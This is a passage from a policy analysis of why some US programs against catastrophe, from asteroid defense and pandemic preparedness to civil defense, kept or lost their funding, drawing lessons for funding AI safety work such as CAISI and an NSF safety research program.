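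In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 meters wide, which could devastate a region, by 2020. This target was much harder because these objects are far more numerous and much fainter than larger ones. The law only authorized the search and didn't specify any funding.

Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, calculated that NASA then spent less than $4 million a year on the search for about five years. That was less than employees at NASA headquarters spent on travel. Even in 2014, after the budget had begun to grow, NASA had just one full-time employee overseeing the program, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40 percent of the estimated population, and the 2020 deadline was out of reach.

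The asteroid search was nearly ideal to promote as protection against catastrophe. Nobody wants an impact, the danger is easy to explain, and Congress had written the goal into law. Yet the program received little money until it could also offer something besides that protection.

### What made the asteroid budget grow?

Although Casey Dreier works for The Planetary Society, which campaigns for asteroid defense, Dreier gave most of the credit to astronauts and a laboratory in Maryland rather than to campaigners or scientific arguments.

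| Fiscal year | Total | Search and tracking | DART mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.3 million | $3.3 million | – |
| 2009 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | – |
| 2010 | $5.8 million | $5.8 million | – |
| 2011 | $7.8 million | $7.8 million | – |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | $20.4 million | – |
| 2013 | $20.5 million | $20.5 million | – |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | $40.5 million | – |
| 2015 | $40.0 million | $40.0 million | – |
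| 2016 | $50.0 million | $43.6 million | $6.4 million |
| 2017 | $60.0 million | $43.9 million | $16.1 million |
| 2018 | $76.0 million | $35.0 million | $41.0 million |
| 2019 | $157.0 million | $59.0 million | $98.0 million |

NASA made its first large request for money to detect asteroids in early 2010. The National Research Council had just published a report on how more money would improve detection, but President Obama was also canceling a program to return astronauts to the Moon and wanted another destination for them. NASA justified the increase partly by describing asteroids as possible "destinations and resources" for exploration. The money arrived a year later than requested. NASA then asked to double the budget for fiscal 2014. At the time, it was planning to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit, and it first had to find a suitable one.

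Dreier thinks the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 is unlikely to have caused the fiscal 2014 increase, because the White House had already settled on the $40 million request. The budget figures support this view. Congress gave the program exactly what the president asked for in fiscal 2014 and 2015, and the total didn't change between those years. SpacePolicyOnline says the explosion "galvanized interest" in the threat, which may have made the increase easier to defend. NASA did set up an office for planetary defense in 2016, but there was no sudden surge in funding.

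The next jump in the budget came from DART, a spacecraft designed to hit an asteroid and change its path. Congress began paying for it in fiscal 2017, before NASA had formally proposed the mission. Dreier attributes this early funding to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART and had no other planetary mission lined up after finishing a solar probe. DART accounted for about 86 percent of the budget's growth between fiscal 2016 and 2019. Money for finding asteroids fell in fiscal 2018, while DART's funding more than doubled.

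In September 2022, DART struck Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and shortened the moon's orbit by about half an hour. The mission successfully tested deflection, but an advocate who wanted NASA to meet the 2005 law's detection target would have put more of the money into telescopes. That advocate might also admit that a small telescope budget became a program that could carry out space missions because of the Maryland laboratory's needs.

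In fiscal 2018 NASA renamed the program "Planetary Defense" and moved it from a minor research account to its own major budget line, next to Mars exploration. Its budget had already been growing for years, so the more dramatic name can't have started the growth. In 2017 the Trump administration canceled the plan to move an asteroid for astronauts, which had helped justify the program, but the planetary defense budget kept rising.

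### Why is NEO Surveyor still on the ground?

NASA needs a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to meet the 2005 target in a reasonable time. It will look for the heat of asteroids that reflect too little sunlight for ground-based telescopes to find easily. When NASA announced its plans for the mission in 2019, officials expected it to reach the 90 percent target 15 years sooner than ground-based telescopes would.

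The mission soon faced cuts within NASA's own budget. Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, an appeal for $210 million in fiscal 2024, cites "major" reductions in fiscal 2022 and 2023 despite support from both parties in Congress. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* put the whole planetary defense program at about $200 million a year by then but called its funding "tenuous". The money was at risk because NASA officials had other missions to pay for from the same science budget, not because anyone had turned against asteroid defense.

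NASA later committed to a cost of $1.2 billion and a launch by June 2028. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reported that members of both parties praised the mission at a 2025 House hearing, where they heard that it could launch ahead of schedule, in late 2027. As of April 2026, NASA was still preparing for a 2027 launch, according to TribLive. Even if the telescope launches on time, NASA will miss the 2005 law's deadline by well over a decade because the survey takes years.

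Members had a new reason to attend that hearing, because early in 2025 astronomers gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a more than 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before better observations ruled out the danger. The asteroid drew attention to the program even though it was too small to count toward the 2005 target. The Space Review reported that it was probably 40 to 90 meters wide.

Funding for other parts of the program has been less secure. Apophis, an asteroid larger than the Empire State Building, will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. NASA had considered sending an existing spacecraft to study it, but the president's fiscal 2026 request proposed ending that mission, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make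 it harder* reported that the same request would have cut the science budget, which includes planetary defense, by 47 percent.

Congress rejected most of those cuts, and the administration proposed a similar NASA total of $18.8 billion for fiscal 2027. The Senate committee's bill would provide $24.9 billion. Planetary defense funding is difficult to follow through these proposals because NASA left out what it spent in the last completed year, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*.

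### What do the two programs have in common?

| Question | Nunn–Lugar | Asteroid search |
|---|---|---|
| Champions | Nunn, Lugar and Domenici | Members of both parties, the Obama White House and space advocates |
| Sheltering budget | Defense | NASA science |
| Measure of progress | Weapons eliminated | Share of large asteroids found |
| Main contractors | American companies | Laboratories in Maryland, California and Utah |
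| Helpful events | Soviet collapse, September 11 | Chelyabinsk and 2024 YR4, though mostly for attention |
| Industry that stood to lose | None | None |

Both programs had narrow aims and offered supporters other reasons to pay for them. Perry called threat reduction "defense by other means" and argued that destroying a missile cost far less than deterring its use. Other supporters valued the contracts or, later, the chance to keep weapons from terrorists. The asteroid search helped plan astronaut missions and gave a Maryland laboratory something to build.

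Most of these reasons supported the same purchase. The same telescope finds both destinations for astronauts and threats to Earth, and scrapping a missile serves both people who fear war and people who want to save money. Nunn–Lugar also added separate purchases, such as housing, but Congress eventually removed them. The two programs are better examples of what Sunstein describes, people agreeing on a specific outcome for different reasons, than of big-tent framing. Supporters of "trustworthy AI" have no single purchase that they all support.

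Being part of larger budgets helped protect these programs because they took up so little of them. The first $400 million for Nunn–Lugar was about 0.14 percent of that year's $291 billion defense bill, and planetary defense took 0.7 percent of NASA's budget in 2019. But a program inside a larger budget can also lose money because of decisions unrelated to it. NEO Surveyor lost money to other NASA missions, and a cut to all of NASA's science would have reduced funding for the asteroid search even though both parties supported the search.

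Like these programs, CAISI is part of a larger budget that protects it, and no industry stands to lose much from its work. But it has no large contractor whose home-state senator will fight for its funding, and it has no good measure of progress. Astronomers can report what share of large asteroids they have found because they can estimate how many exist. CAISI can't report what share of dangerous AI abilities it has caught, since nobody can estimate how many such abilities future models will have. It could instead report how many of the most capable models it tested for a fixed list of dangers before their release. Appropriators would learn more from that number than from the number of reports CAISI published.

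## Which programs against catastrophe have lost funding, and why?

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but Congress never funded the federal government's main plan to prepare for the next pandemic. Funding for vaccines, drugs and emergency supplies continued and in some years grew. A program that looked for dangerous viruses abroad closed, and a White House office that Congress had created to coordinate preparedness spent a year without staff. The pandemic strengthened the case for all of this work, so it can't explain why some parts did so much better than others.

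### What became of the $65 billion plan?

In September 2021 President Biden's White House published a ten-year plan, costing about $65.3 billion, to speed up vaccine development and improve the response to outbreaks. Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal* compared its design, with a "mission control" center, to the Apollo program. Vaccines would get $24.2 billion and drug treatments $11.8 billion, according to BioSpace's *White House Lays Out $65 Billion Pandemic Preparedness Plan*. Together these are more than half of the total.

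Officials openly justified the plan as a way to prevent a catastrophe. The White House (2021) argued that prevention would cost very little compared with the lives and money lost in a pandemic, and added, "It's hard to imagine a higher return on national investment."

The administration hoped to get the first $15 billion through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Democrats held just 50 seats, so any one of them could stop the bill. Joe Manchin of West Virginia did so in December 2021, mainly because of its overall cost and the risk of inflation. The smaller bill that Congress passed in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, didn't fund the plan. Biden had also asked for $88.2 billion over five years in the fiscal 2023 budget, and Congress didn't provide that either.

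The plan failed because no group with enough votes treated it as essential once the larger package had to shrink. Members of Congress never voted on it by itself, so its failure doesn't show that they rejected it. The outcome is still discouraging for anyone who expects a disaster to secure funding, since the White House made its request while COVID-19 was killing well over a thousand Americans a day.

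### Why did PREDICT end just before the pandemic?

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) started PREDICT in 2009, after outbreaks of bird flu raised fears of a human pandemic. Researchers tested bats, rodents, primates and people in about 30 countries for unknown viruses, and trained local laboratories to find them. The University of California, Davis led the work. The program cost roughly $200 million over ten years, about as much as NASA was spending on planetary defense each year by the early 2020s.

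Field work for PREDICT, USAID's program to find animal viruses that could infect people, ended in September 2019, three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first COVID-19 cases. USAID officials said the program ended because it had reached the end of its second five-year term. Dennis Carroll, who had designed it and left the agency around that time, told the New York Times that cautious officials had become uncomfortable with the work. Both explanations could be true, because an agency that dislikes a program can let it expire instead of canceling it. In April 2020 USAID gave the researchers about $2 million in emergency money to help with the new coronavirus, but this did not revive the program.

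PREDICT's researchers found more than 900 new viruses, but scientists involved in the work later estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.7 million undiscovered ones. The program had therefore found less than a tenth of a percent of the total. Its researchers also couldn't show that finding a virus had prevented an outbreak, whereas Nunn–Lugar's managers could point to destroyed missiles.

The COVID-19 pandemic made it harder to fund the search for unknown viruses. EcoHealth Alliance, a partner in USAID's PREDICT program, had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became the center of the dispute over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In 2021 USAID began a $125 million successor to PREDICT, DEEP VZN. According to David Willman's report in the BMJ, USAID ended DEEP VZN early, in 2023, after scientists, senators and some White House officials warned that collecting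 unknown viruses could itself start a pandemic. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

Critics and supporters of DEEP VZN both wanted to prevent a pandemic, but they disagreed about whether the work made one more or less likely. No political label would have resolved that disagreement. AI safety has a similar problem whenever a test requires researchers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

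### How did the main preparedness law lapse?

Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) in 2006. It provides the legal basis for much of the health department's emergency work, and Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time changing it in response to recent emergencies. Many of its provisions expired in September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). Congress has since passed temporary extensions for some of them.

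Explanations for the lapse differ. Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023) emphasizes opposition from the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans. One member, Chip Roy of Texas, worried that a catchall funding bill could increase federal power to promote vaccines. Reiling (2026), of the Global Health Technologies Coalition, describes a more ordinary legislative failure. The Senate added provisions on drug prices and shortages to its version, while House Republicans and Democrats introduced separate bills after failing to agree.

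In late 2024 negotiators put the renewal into a large end-of-year package. They removed it, along with many other provisions, after members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the legislation's size and scope (Murphy, 2026, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*). The broad coalition was part of the problem, because each provision that gave somebody a reason to support the package also added to the size that drew objections. An uncontroversial stockpile program was dropped along with the other provisions.

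Not all conservatives oppose the law. Andy Harris of Maryland, who became chairman of the Freedom Caucus in 2024, said at a 2026 panel that renewing it was important and that the biological defense budget was inadequate.

On November 24, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a new version, the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which keeps the old initials but drops the word "pandemic". The sponsors give quite different reasons for the bill in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Trahan mentions measles, flu, hospitals and local health departments. Dunn mentions Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions, and presents biodefense as a matter of national security. If the bill passes, it will be a good example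 of a common carrier in Schickler's sense.

The lapse hardly affected the largest budgets. In March 2024, six months after the provisions expired, congressional negotiators agreed to add $65 million for developing vaccines and treatments and $15 million for the national stockpile, according to Axios (2024). But the lapse created uncertainty for companies and health departments that want to plan several years ahead.

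### What happened to the White House pandemic office?

In December 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the agencies that deal with outbreaks. Its director has a seat on the National Security Council and must report to Congress every two years. The law lets the director hire up to 25 staff, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*. It sets no minimum, as with the "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

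The White House pandemic office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Nikki Romanik, who helped lead the office, wrote in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that it had more than 20 experts, a count that may include people on loan from other agencies. Only six employees were left when President Trump took office in January 2025, and all six had gone by the end of June.

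Accounts also differ on who was in charge. NOTUS describes Gerald Parker, who resigned that summer, as the official appointed to lead the office. Romanik says Parker never became its director and worked for the National Security Council instead. After Parker left, neither body had a senior official for pandemics.

The office stayed empty until July 2026, when Sara Brenner, formerly of the Food and Drug Administration, arrived on loan from the health department. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Brenner as director but the post of coordinator for global health security as vacant. The National Security Council also brought back Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The government was by then facing another large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and had again added some staff in response to an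 emergency.

The White House told NOTUS that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* partly defends this arrangement, arguing that a separate office had split pandemic work from other biodefense and that a reorganization doesn't necessarily leave the country less prepared. The drop in staffing makes this defense less convincing. As many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, but the same article cites a Washington Post report that at times in the second Trump administration nobody worked on it full time.

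The staff shortage seems to have delayed a policy that President Trump wanted. In 2025 Trump signed an order against "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, and gave officials 180 days to write several new guidelines. They still hadn't released the guidelines a year later. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible for them kept leaving.

Congress can create an office by law, but it can't easily make a president use it. The work nearly stopped after the change of party, even though the legal mandate remained. A statute such as Obernolte's bill would therefore protect an AI program less than it appears to, especially if the program consists mostly of government staff.

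### Which pandemic money survived?

Most of the remaining money pays for medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, tests and equipment for emergencies. The health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) manages the programs that provide them. Its largest parts are the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop products; Project BioShield, which buys products against attacks with unconventional weapons; and the Strategic National Stockpile.

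| Program | What the money mainly pays for | Recent position |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | Product development by companies | $1 billion in fiscal 2026 |
| Project BioShield | Late development and purchases from companies | $850 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Buying and storing supplies | $1 billion in fiscal 2026 |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | Planning and training through state grants | House bill would cut $237 million in fiscal 2027 |
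| White House pandemic office | Staff | One official since July 2026 |
| PREDICT | Virus surveillance abroad | Ended |

The Senate Appropriations Committee put ASPR's total for fiscal 2026 at $3.7 billion, with more than three-quarters going to countermeasures and the stockpile. Biden's $65.3 billion plan alone would have received an average of $6.5 billion a year if Congress had fully funded it over ten years.

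BioShield's funding has been unusually secure from the start. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for it over ten years, so that drug companies would know the government could pay for products that had no other buyer. Unlike most programs against catastrophe, BioShield also has suppliers who will argue for its funding in Washington. Phyllis Arthur of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, told the 2026 panel that Harris attended that steady funding for BARDA and BioShield assures companies they have a partner who will share the risk.

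The House Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2027 bill, reported in June 2026, continued the pattern. It would cut the health department's budget by $4.5 billion, or 4 percent, according to the committee's Democrats. Yet the committee's Republican majority promised $105 million more for medical countermeasures and justified the increase as strengthening biodefense. The bill would also stop the stockpile from buying Chinese supplies, a ban that the committee said would help American manufacturers.

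R&D World reported that ASPR as a whole would lose $44 million because of the $237 million cut to hospital preparedness. GAO's *Improved Coordination Needed for HHS’s Emergency Preparedness Programs* (2026) found that states and other jurisdictions received almost $900 million in fiscal 2024 from the hospital program and a similar program for public health departments. The cut equals about a quarter of that amount, and it would come as the administration is asking states to take over more of the responsibility for disasters. Congress hadn't agreed on a final bill by early December 2026.

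Hospital grants also bring money to members' districts, so local benefit can't fully explain the difference. The grants pay for plans, exercises and coordinators, which are hard to show to the public and easy for a budget office to call a state responsibility. Countermeasures are also easier to justify as security spending, because a foreign enemy could use anthrax and only the federal government is likely to stockpile a drug for it.

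Even within BARDA, work on products against newly emerging diseases has no predictable funding of its own. Reiling's coalition cites an estimate that BARDA needs $775 million for this work. Most of the money for it has come through emergency bills after outbreaks such as Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. Julie Gerberding, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called this pattern "boom and bust" at the same panel.

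A large budget doesn't protect every project within it. In August 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. canceled 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. A powerful industry backed the projects, and Congress continued to fund the program they belonged to. An advocate who thinks mRNA is the best defense against an unknown virus would count this as a serious fall in the share of BARDA's budget spent on relevant work, though the fall isn't visible in BARDA's total appropriation.

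The labels don't explain these results very well. Staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases were ordered to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. But under the same president, the House committee used "biodefense" to justify its $105 million increase for countermeasures at another agency in the same department.

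### Did the law on global catastrophic risk lead to a budget?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is probably the purest example of catastrophe framing in US law. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, wrote it, and Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

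The act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess these risks over the next 30 years and report again every ten years. It also required a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe and an exercise to test the strategy.

RAND, a research organization, published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, largely because of human activity. They treated AI partly as a risk that could worsen the others.

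The act created duties but no program with its own money, and there is no known standing budget for the rest of the work. Homeland Security already had a contract with a research center that RAND runs, so it could get the assessment without a new appropriation. An exercise or a food supply for millions of people would cost far more.

Members of Congress were therefore willing to put "extinction" into law, at least in a bill thousands of pages long that they had to pass anyway. That is evidence against the claim that the word alone frightens them off. It is only weak evidence of whether they would fund a program under such a name, because nobody is known to have asked appropriators for a dedicated budget line. The act is better evidence that an authorization can lead to a good report and nothing further when it has no money, no budget official to defend it and no company that wants the work.

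### When do federal programs die?

The best evidence on how often programs lose their funding comes from *After Enactment*, a 2010 study by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. They followed all 2,059 federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003 and recorded cuts, alterations and eliminations. They also compared the parties' strength in each later Congress with their strength in the Congress that created the program.

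Berry, Burden and Howell found that Congress often cut, changed and ended federal programs, which many scholars had assumed last more or less forever. It did so more often when control of Congress had switched parties. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* gives the example of 1981, President Reagan's first year, when program terminations jumped. Republicans also took control of the Senate that year, so the example can't show whether the new president or the change in Congress caused the jump. The full set of programs is a better test because it covers more than three decades and several changes of control.

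A small difference in a program's yearly risk of ending can add up over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 4 percent a year under a friendly Congress and 6 percent under a hostile one. The program would have a 72 percent chance of lasting eight years under the friendly Congress and a 61 percent chance under the hostile one.

The study supports the idea that a program needs supporters in both parties, but it doesn't test labels. It mainly compares Congresses, not programs with broad and narrow names. A program called "trustworthy AI" could still have support from only one party, and Nunn–Lugar had support from both under a narrow name, the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act. To test labels, researchers could have readers classify the stated purpose of each of the 2,059 programs as broad or narrow, then check which kind lasted longer after a change of party. They would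 also have to control for each program's size and how many members of each party had voted for it.

Party control is also only a rough guide to what members want. A Republican Congress passed the preparedness law in 2006, but some of the strongest opposition to renewing it in 2023 came from House Republicans. COVID-19 had changed what many in the party thought about vaccines and federal health agencies. And a study of programs that Congress ends or changes could miss the White House pandemic office, which remained in law with no staff.

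### What separates the survivors from the rest?

The same questions that applied to Nunn–Lugar and the asteroid search give a mixed picture when they cover the newer cases.

| Question | Nunn–Lugar | Asteroid search | Medical countermeasures | PREDICT | White House pandemic office | Catastrophic risk act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions | Nunn, Lugar, Domenici | Members of both parties, space advocates | Richard Burr until 2023, then Dunn and Trahan | A USAID official | Patty Murray and Burr | Portman and Peters |
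| Sheltering budget | Defense | NASA science | Health department | Foreign aid | White House | None |
| Measure of progress | Weapons eliminated | Share of large asteroids found | Products developed and stockpiled | Viruses found | None | One report |
| Main recipients | American companies | American laboratories | American companies | Universities and nonprofits | Its own staff | RAND |
| Helpful events | Soviet collapse, September 11 | Chelyabinsk, 2024 YR4 | Anthrax letters, COVID-19 | Bird flu | COVID-19 | None clear |
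| Industry that stood to lose | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Result | Survived, now shrinking | Survived and grew | Survived | Ended | Emptied, now one official | No known standing budget |

None of the six programs had an industrial opponent, so the lack of one doesn't explain why some kept their funding and others lost it. Lacking an opponent may still be necessary for survival, but it clearly isn't enough. A disaster isn't enough either. COVID-19 killed far more Americans than September 11, and it helped vaccine makers much more than the officials who coordinate the response.

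Differences in contracts fit the results better. The three surviving programs regularly make large purchases from American companies or laboratories, which then have reason to lobby Congress every year. The pandemic office had no suppliers. PREDICT paid an American university, but its budget of about $20 million a year was spread over so many partners and countries that nobody in Congress had much to defend.

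Support from long-serving champions may also help explain which programs kept their funding. Lugar defended threat reduction in the Senate for more than 20 years. Burr, a North Carolina Republican, led the 2006 preparedness law and helped write the law that created the pandemic office. Burr and Portman both retired from the Senate on January 3, 2023, less than two weeks after President Biden signed the catastrophic risk act and five days after he signed the law creating the office. The preparedness law lapsed nine months later. Countermeasures kept their funding, so losing a champion may matter less to a program whose suppliers can find a new one.

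The surviving programs also had their own budget lines in bills that many other people wanted to pass, and a product or count that members of Congress could understand. PREDICT had a count too, but it covered so little of the problem that it was of little use in a budget hearing.

Programs named for a catastrophe have had mixed success in winning public money. "Planetary Defense" did well under that name, but the catastrophic risk act got no lasting money under its own, and "pandemic preparedness" covers both a billion-dollar stockpile and an office with one official. These cases suggest that an advocate would do better to focus on who will receive the money, and who will ask for it again in five years, than on whether the title mentions a disaster.

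That advice rests on only six cases, with nearly as many possible explanations. The cases are also hand-picked. People remember Nunn–Lugar because it lasted and PREDICT because it ended just before a pandemic, but few people write about a small program that lost its funding in its second year. The programs with the largest contracts are also the oldest and have some of the best arguments about foreign enemies, so any of these could explain why they kept their funding. Funding may also lead to lobbying, since a company only lobbies for a program that already has money to spend. And stockpiled drugs expire, which gives Congress a reason to buy more regardless of who sells them.

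## What does dilution cost, and when is it worth paying?

US civil defense began as preparation for enemy attack, mainly nuclear war, and turned into preparation for every kind of emergency. The change took more than 40 years, far longer than any AI safety program has existed, and researchers still disagree about whether it was worthwhile.

### Why did states want a broader civil defense program?

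People were arguing about the purpose of civil defense before Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1950, a year after the Soviet Union became a nuclear power. President Franklin Roosevelt's civil defense office of 1941 combined proposals for air raid defenses, propaganda and support for mayors, as Roberts describes in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (2014). Eleanor Roosevelt, who led the office's volunteer work, wanted it to improve health and education and help the poor. Fiorello LaGuardia, the New York mayor who ran the office, called such programs "sissy stuff" and wanted it to keep a military focus.

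During the Cold War, the pressure for a broader program came mainly from the states. Governors regularly dealt with floods and storms but never with a nuclear attack. North Carolina's governor, for example, created programs in which citizens planned for air attacks as well as floods and hurricanes. Federal officials went along with this because, Roberts argues, preparing for a foreign attack was "a hard sell" unless states also got some everyday use out of the program. President Eisenhower thought civil defense couldn't work unless local people took an interest in it.

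The reasoning was the same as for big-tent framing in AI. Federal officials wanted nuclear preparedness and needed thousands of local officials to provide it, so they let the local officials use the program for something those officials wanted more.

The Nixon administration made "dual use" official policy, meaning the same staff, plans and equipment would serve for both nuclear attacks and natural disasters. In 1979 the government combined civil defense, wartime mobilization and disaster relief in the new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* (Lucie, 2019) says a 1980 change to the law authorized limited use of civil defense resources for natural disasters. In 1993 Congress required the civil defense program to cover "all hazards".

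### What happened to the money and the nuclear work?

The broader program didn't attract large sums. Lucie reports that appropriations for civil defense rarely exceeded $200 million a year, apart from a spike in the early 1960s, and had settled below that level by the 1970s. Prices roughly doubled during the 1970s, so the same budget bought much less by the end of the decade. Appropriations had begun to shrink before dual use became official policy, which suggests that officials broadened the program partly because support was falling. Without dual use, the program might have shrunk further.

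Fear of nuclear war didn't attract large sums for long either. Tensions with the Soviet Union rose again in the 1980s, and the Reagan administration planned to evacuate cities, but Congress still wouldn't pay for nationwide sheltering and evacuation. The cost of protecting a whole population probably deterred members more than the program's name did.

Even so, a large share of FEMA's staff continued to do nuclear work for more than a decade. In the early 1990s, nearly half the agency worked on civil defense and other military-related tasks, and almost a third of its 2,746 full-time employees held classified positions.

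When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, FEMA's nuclear and disaster staffs had been in one agency for 13 years but still barely worked together. FEMA responded badly to the hurricane. A review ordered by Congress found that the agency's National Preparedness Directorate, which did most of the civil defense work, could have helped assess damage and connect local, state and federal officials. The government made little use of the directorate, partly because the federal response plan had no procedure for using it.

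James Lee Witt, who had run Arkansas's emergency office before President Clinton put him in charge of FEMA, ended the civil defense and mobilization programs in November 1993. His 18-page reorganization plan didn't mention either program. He replaced the National Preparedness Directorate, which had 1,019 employees, with one that concentrated on grants and training for state and local emergency managers. Two years later, FEMA had 4.5 positions for its duty to prepare the nation's resources for war. That duty was only one of the old directorate's jobs, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the share of staff assigned to it had clearly fallen sharply.

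Congress repealed the 1950 act in 1994 and moved its remaining powers into the main disaster relief law. Officials have hardly used them since, according to *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (Thomas, Shelton and colleagues, 2026).

### Did breadth save civil defense or end it?

Roberts thinks breadth was one of the civil defense program's strengths. Officials trained volunteers, organized local associations and taught people about fire and flood safety, and states adapted the program to their own hazards. Lucie takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that "all hazards" came to mean natural disasters and that since 1993 the country has had no comprehensive plan to protect civilians and keep its industry running in a major war.

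Roberts and Lucie can both be right, because they judge the program by different standards and concentrate on different periods. Roberts mostly covers the years up to the 1970s and counts anything that helped in a disaster. Lucie counts only preparedness for war and judges the program by what was left of it after 1993. An advocate who wanted to save lives in any emergency would side with Roberts, and one who cared only about nuclear war would side with Lucie.

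Lucie's account doesn't show that the broad mandate ended the nuclear mission. The Soviet Union had dissolved less than two years before Witt closed the programs, and two years after the closure Witt still endorsed the view that the danger of another large war was remote. An agency devoted only to nuclear war might have closed altogether. But the broad mandate made it easier to drop the nuclear work, because Witt could do so without closing the agency and before Congress had repealed the civil defense law.

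Some useful parts of the old civil defense program survived. FEMA still runs public warning systems and maintains plans to keep the government working after an attack, and eight of its ten regional divisions date from the first Cold War civil defense agency. Anyone who wanted to revive civil defense could start from these.

But the all-hazards approach hasn't revived the original mission, even as relations with Russia and China have worsened. Thomas and colleagues found that the National Preparedness Goal, which sets priorities for federal preparedness grants, covers natural hazards, terrorism, pandemics, and cyber and industrial incidents, but has no distinct scenario for an attack by another country. They describe officials shifting attention to terrorism after September 11, to large natural disasters after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, and to public health during the 2009 flu pandemic.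 In a program that covers everything, officials tend to set priorities based on the latest disaster, which is bad for work on a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

An agency's head can also redefine a broad term. According to Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission*, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum in September 2026 that redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services" to keep people safe, limit property damage and let essential work continue. The new definition took effect immediately.

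### What did a narrow AI safety program pay for?

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a much narrower program for AI. Its 2023 call for research proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $10 million a year for fiscal 2023 and 2024. "Learning-enabled" systems contain machine learning software. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a major focus on risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to the program, a quarter of the planned total. According to a forum notice, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, the call followed a year of negotiation.

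The program covered many kinds of machines, but NSF was strict about what counted as safety. It wanted systems that stay safe in extreme or unfamiliar conditions, better ways to notice when a system behaves strangely and, in some cases, methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, which comes close to loss of control. It refused to fund projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. Without such a rule, researchers could present almost any improvement to AI as safety research. NSF also excluded work on protecting AI from attackers, which is the main subject of several of the defense and intelligence programs.

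NSF set two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and expected to make about nine awards a year. In the first round, it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Only two clearly concern generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical guarantees that such systems won't stray from their intended behavior, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to check and enforce limits on what AI programs generate. Many of the other projects deal with robots, self-driving vehicles or power systems. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to test driving software on rare but realistic situations that might make it fail.

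The program's relevant share was therefore two projects out of 11, or 18 percent, by a strict count, and 100 percent by a generous one, since every project was about safety. An advocate worried about catastrophe would probably choose a figure in between, because a method for detecting unfamiliar data could be useful for chatbots as well as robots. The narrow title didn't guarantee that most of the money would go to research on the most capable AI systems, perhaps because many applicants already worked on the safety of machines.

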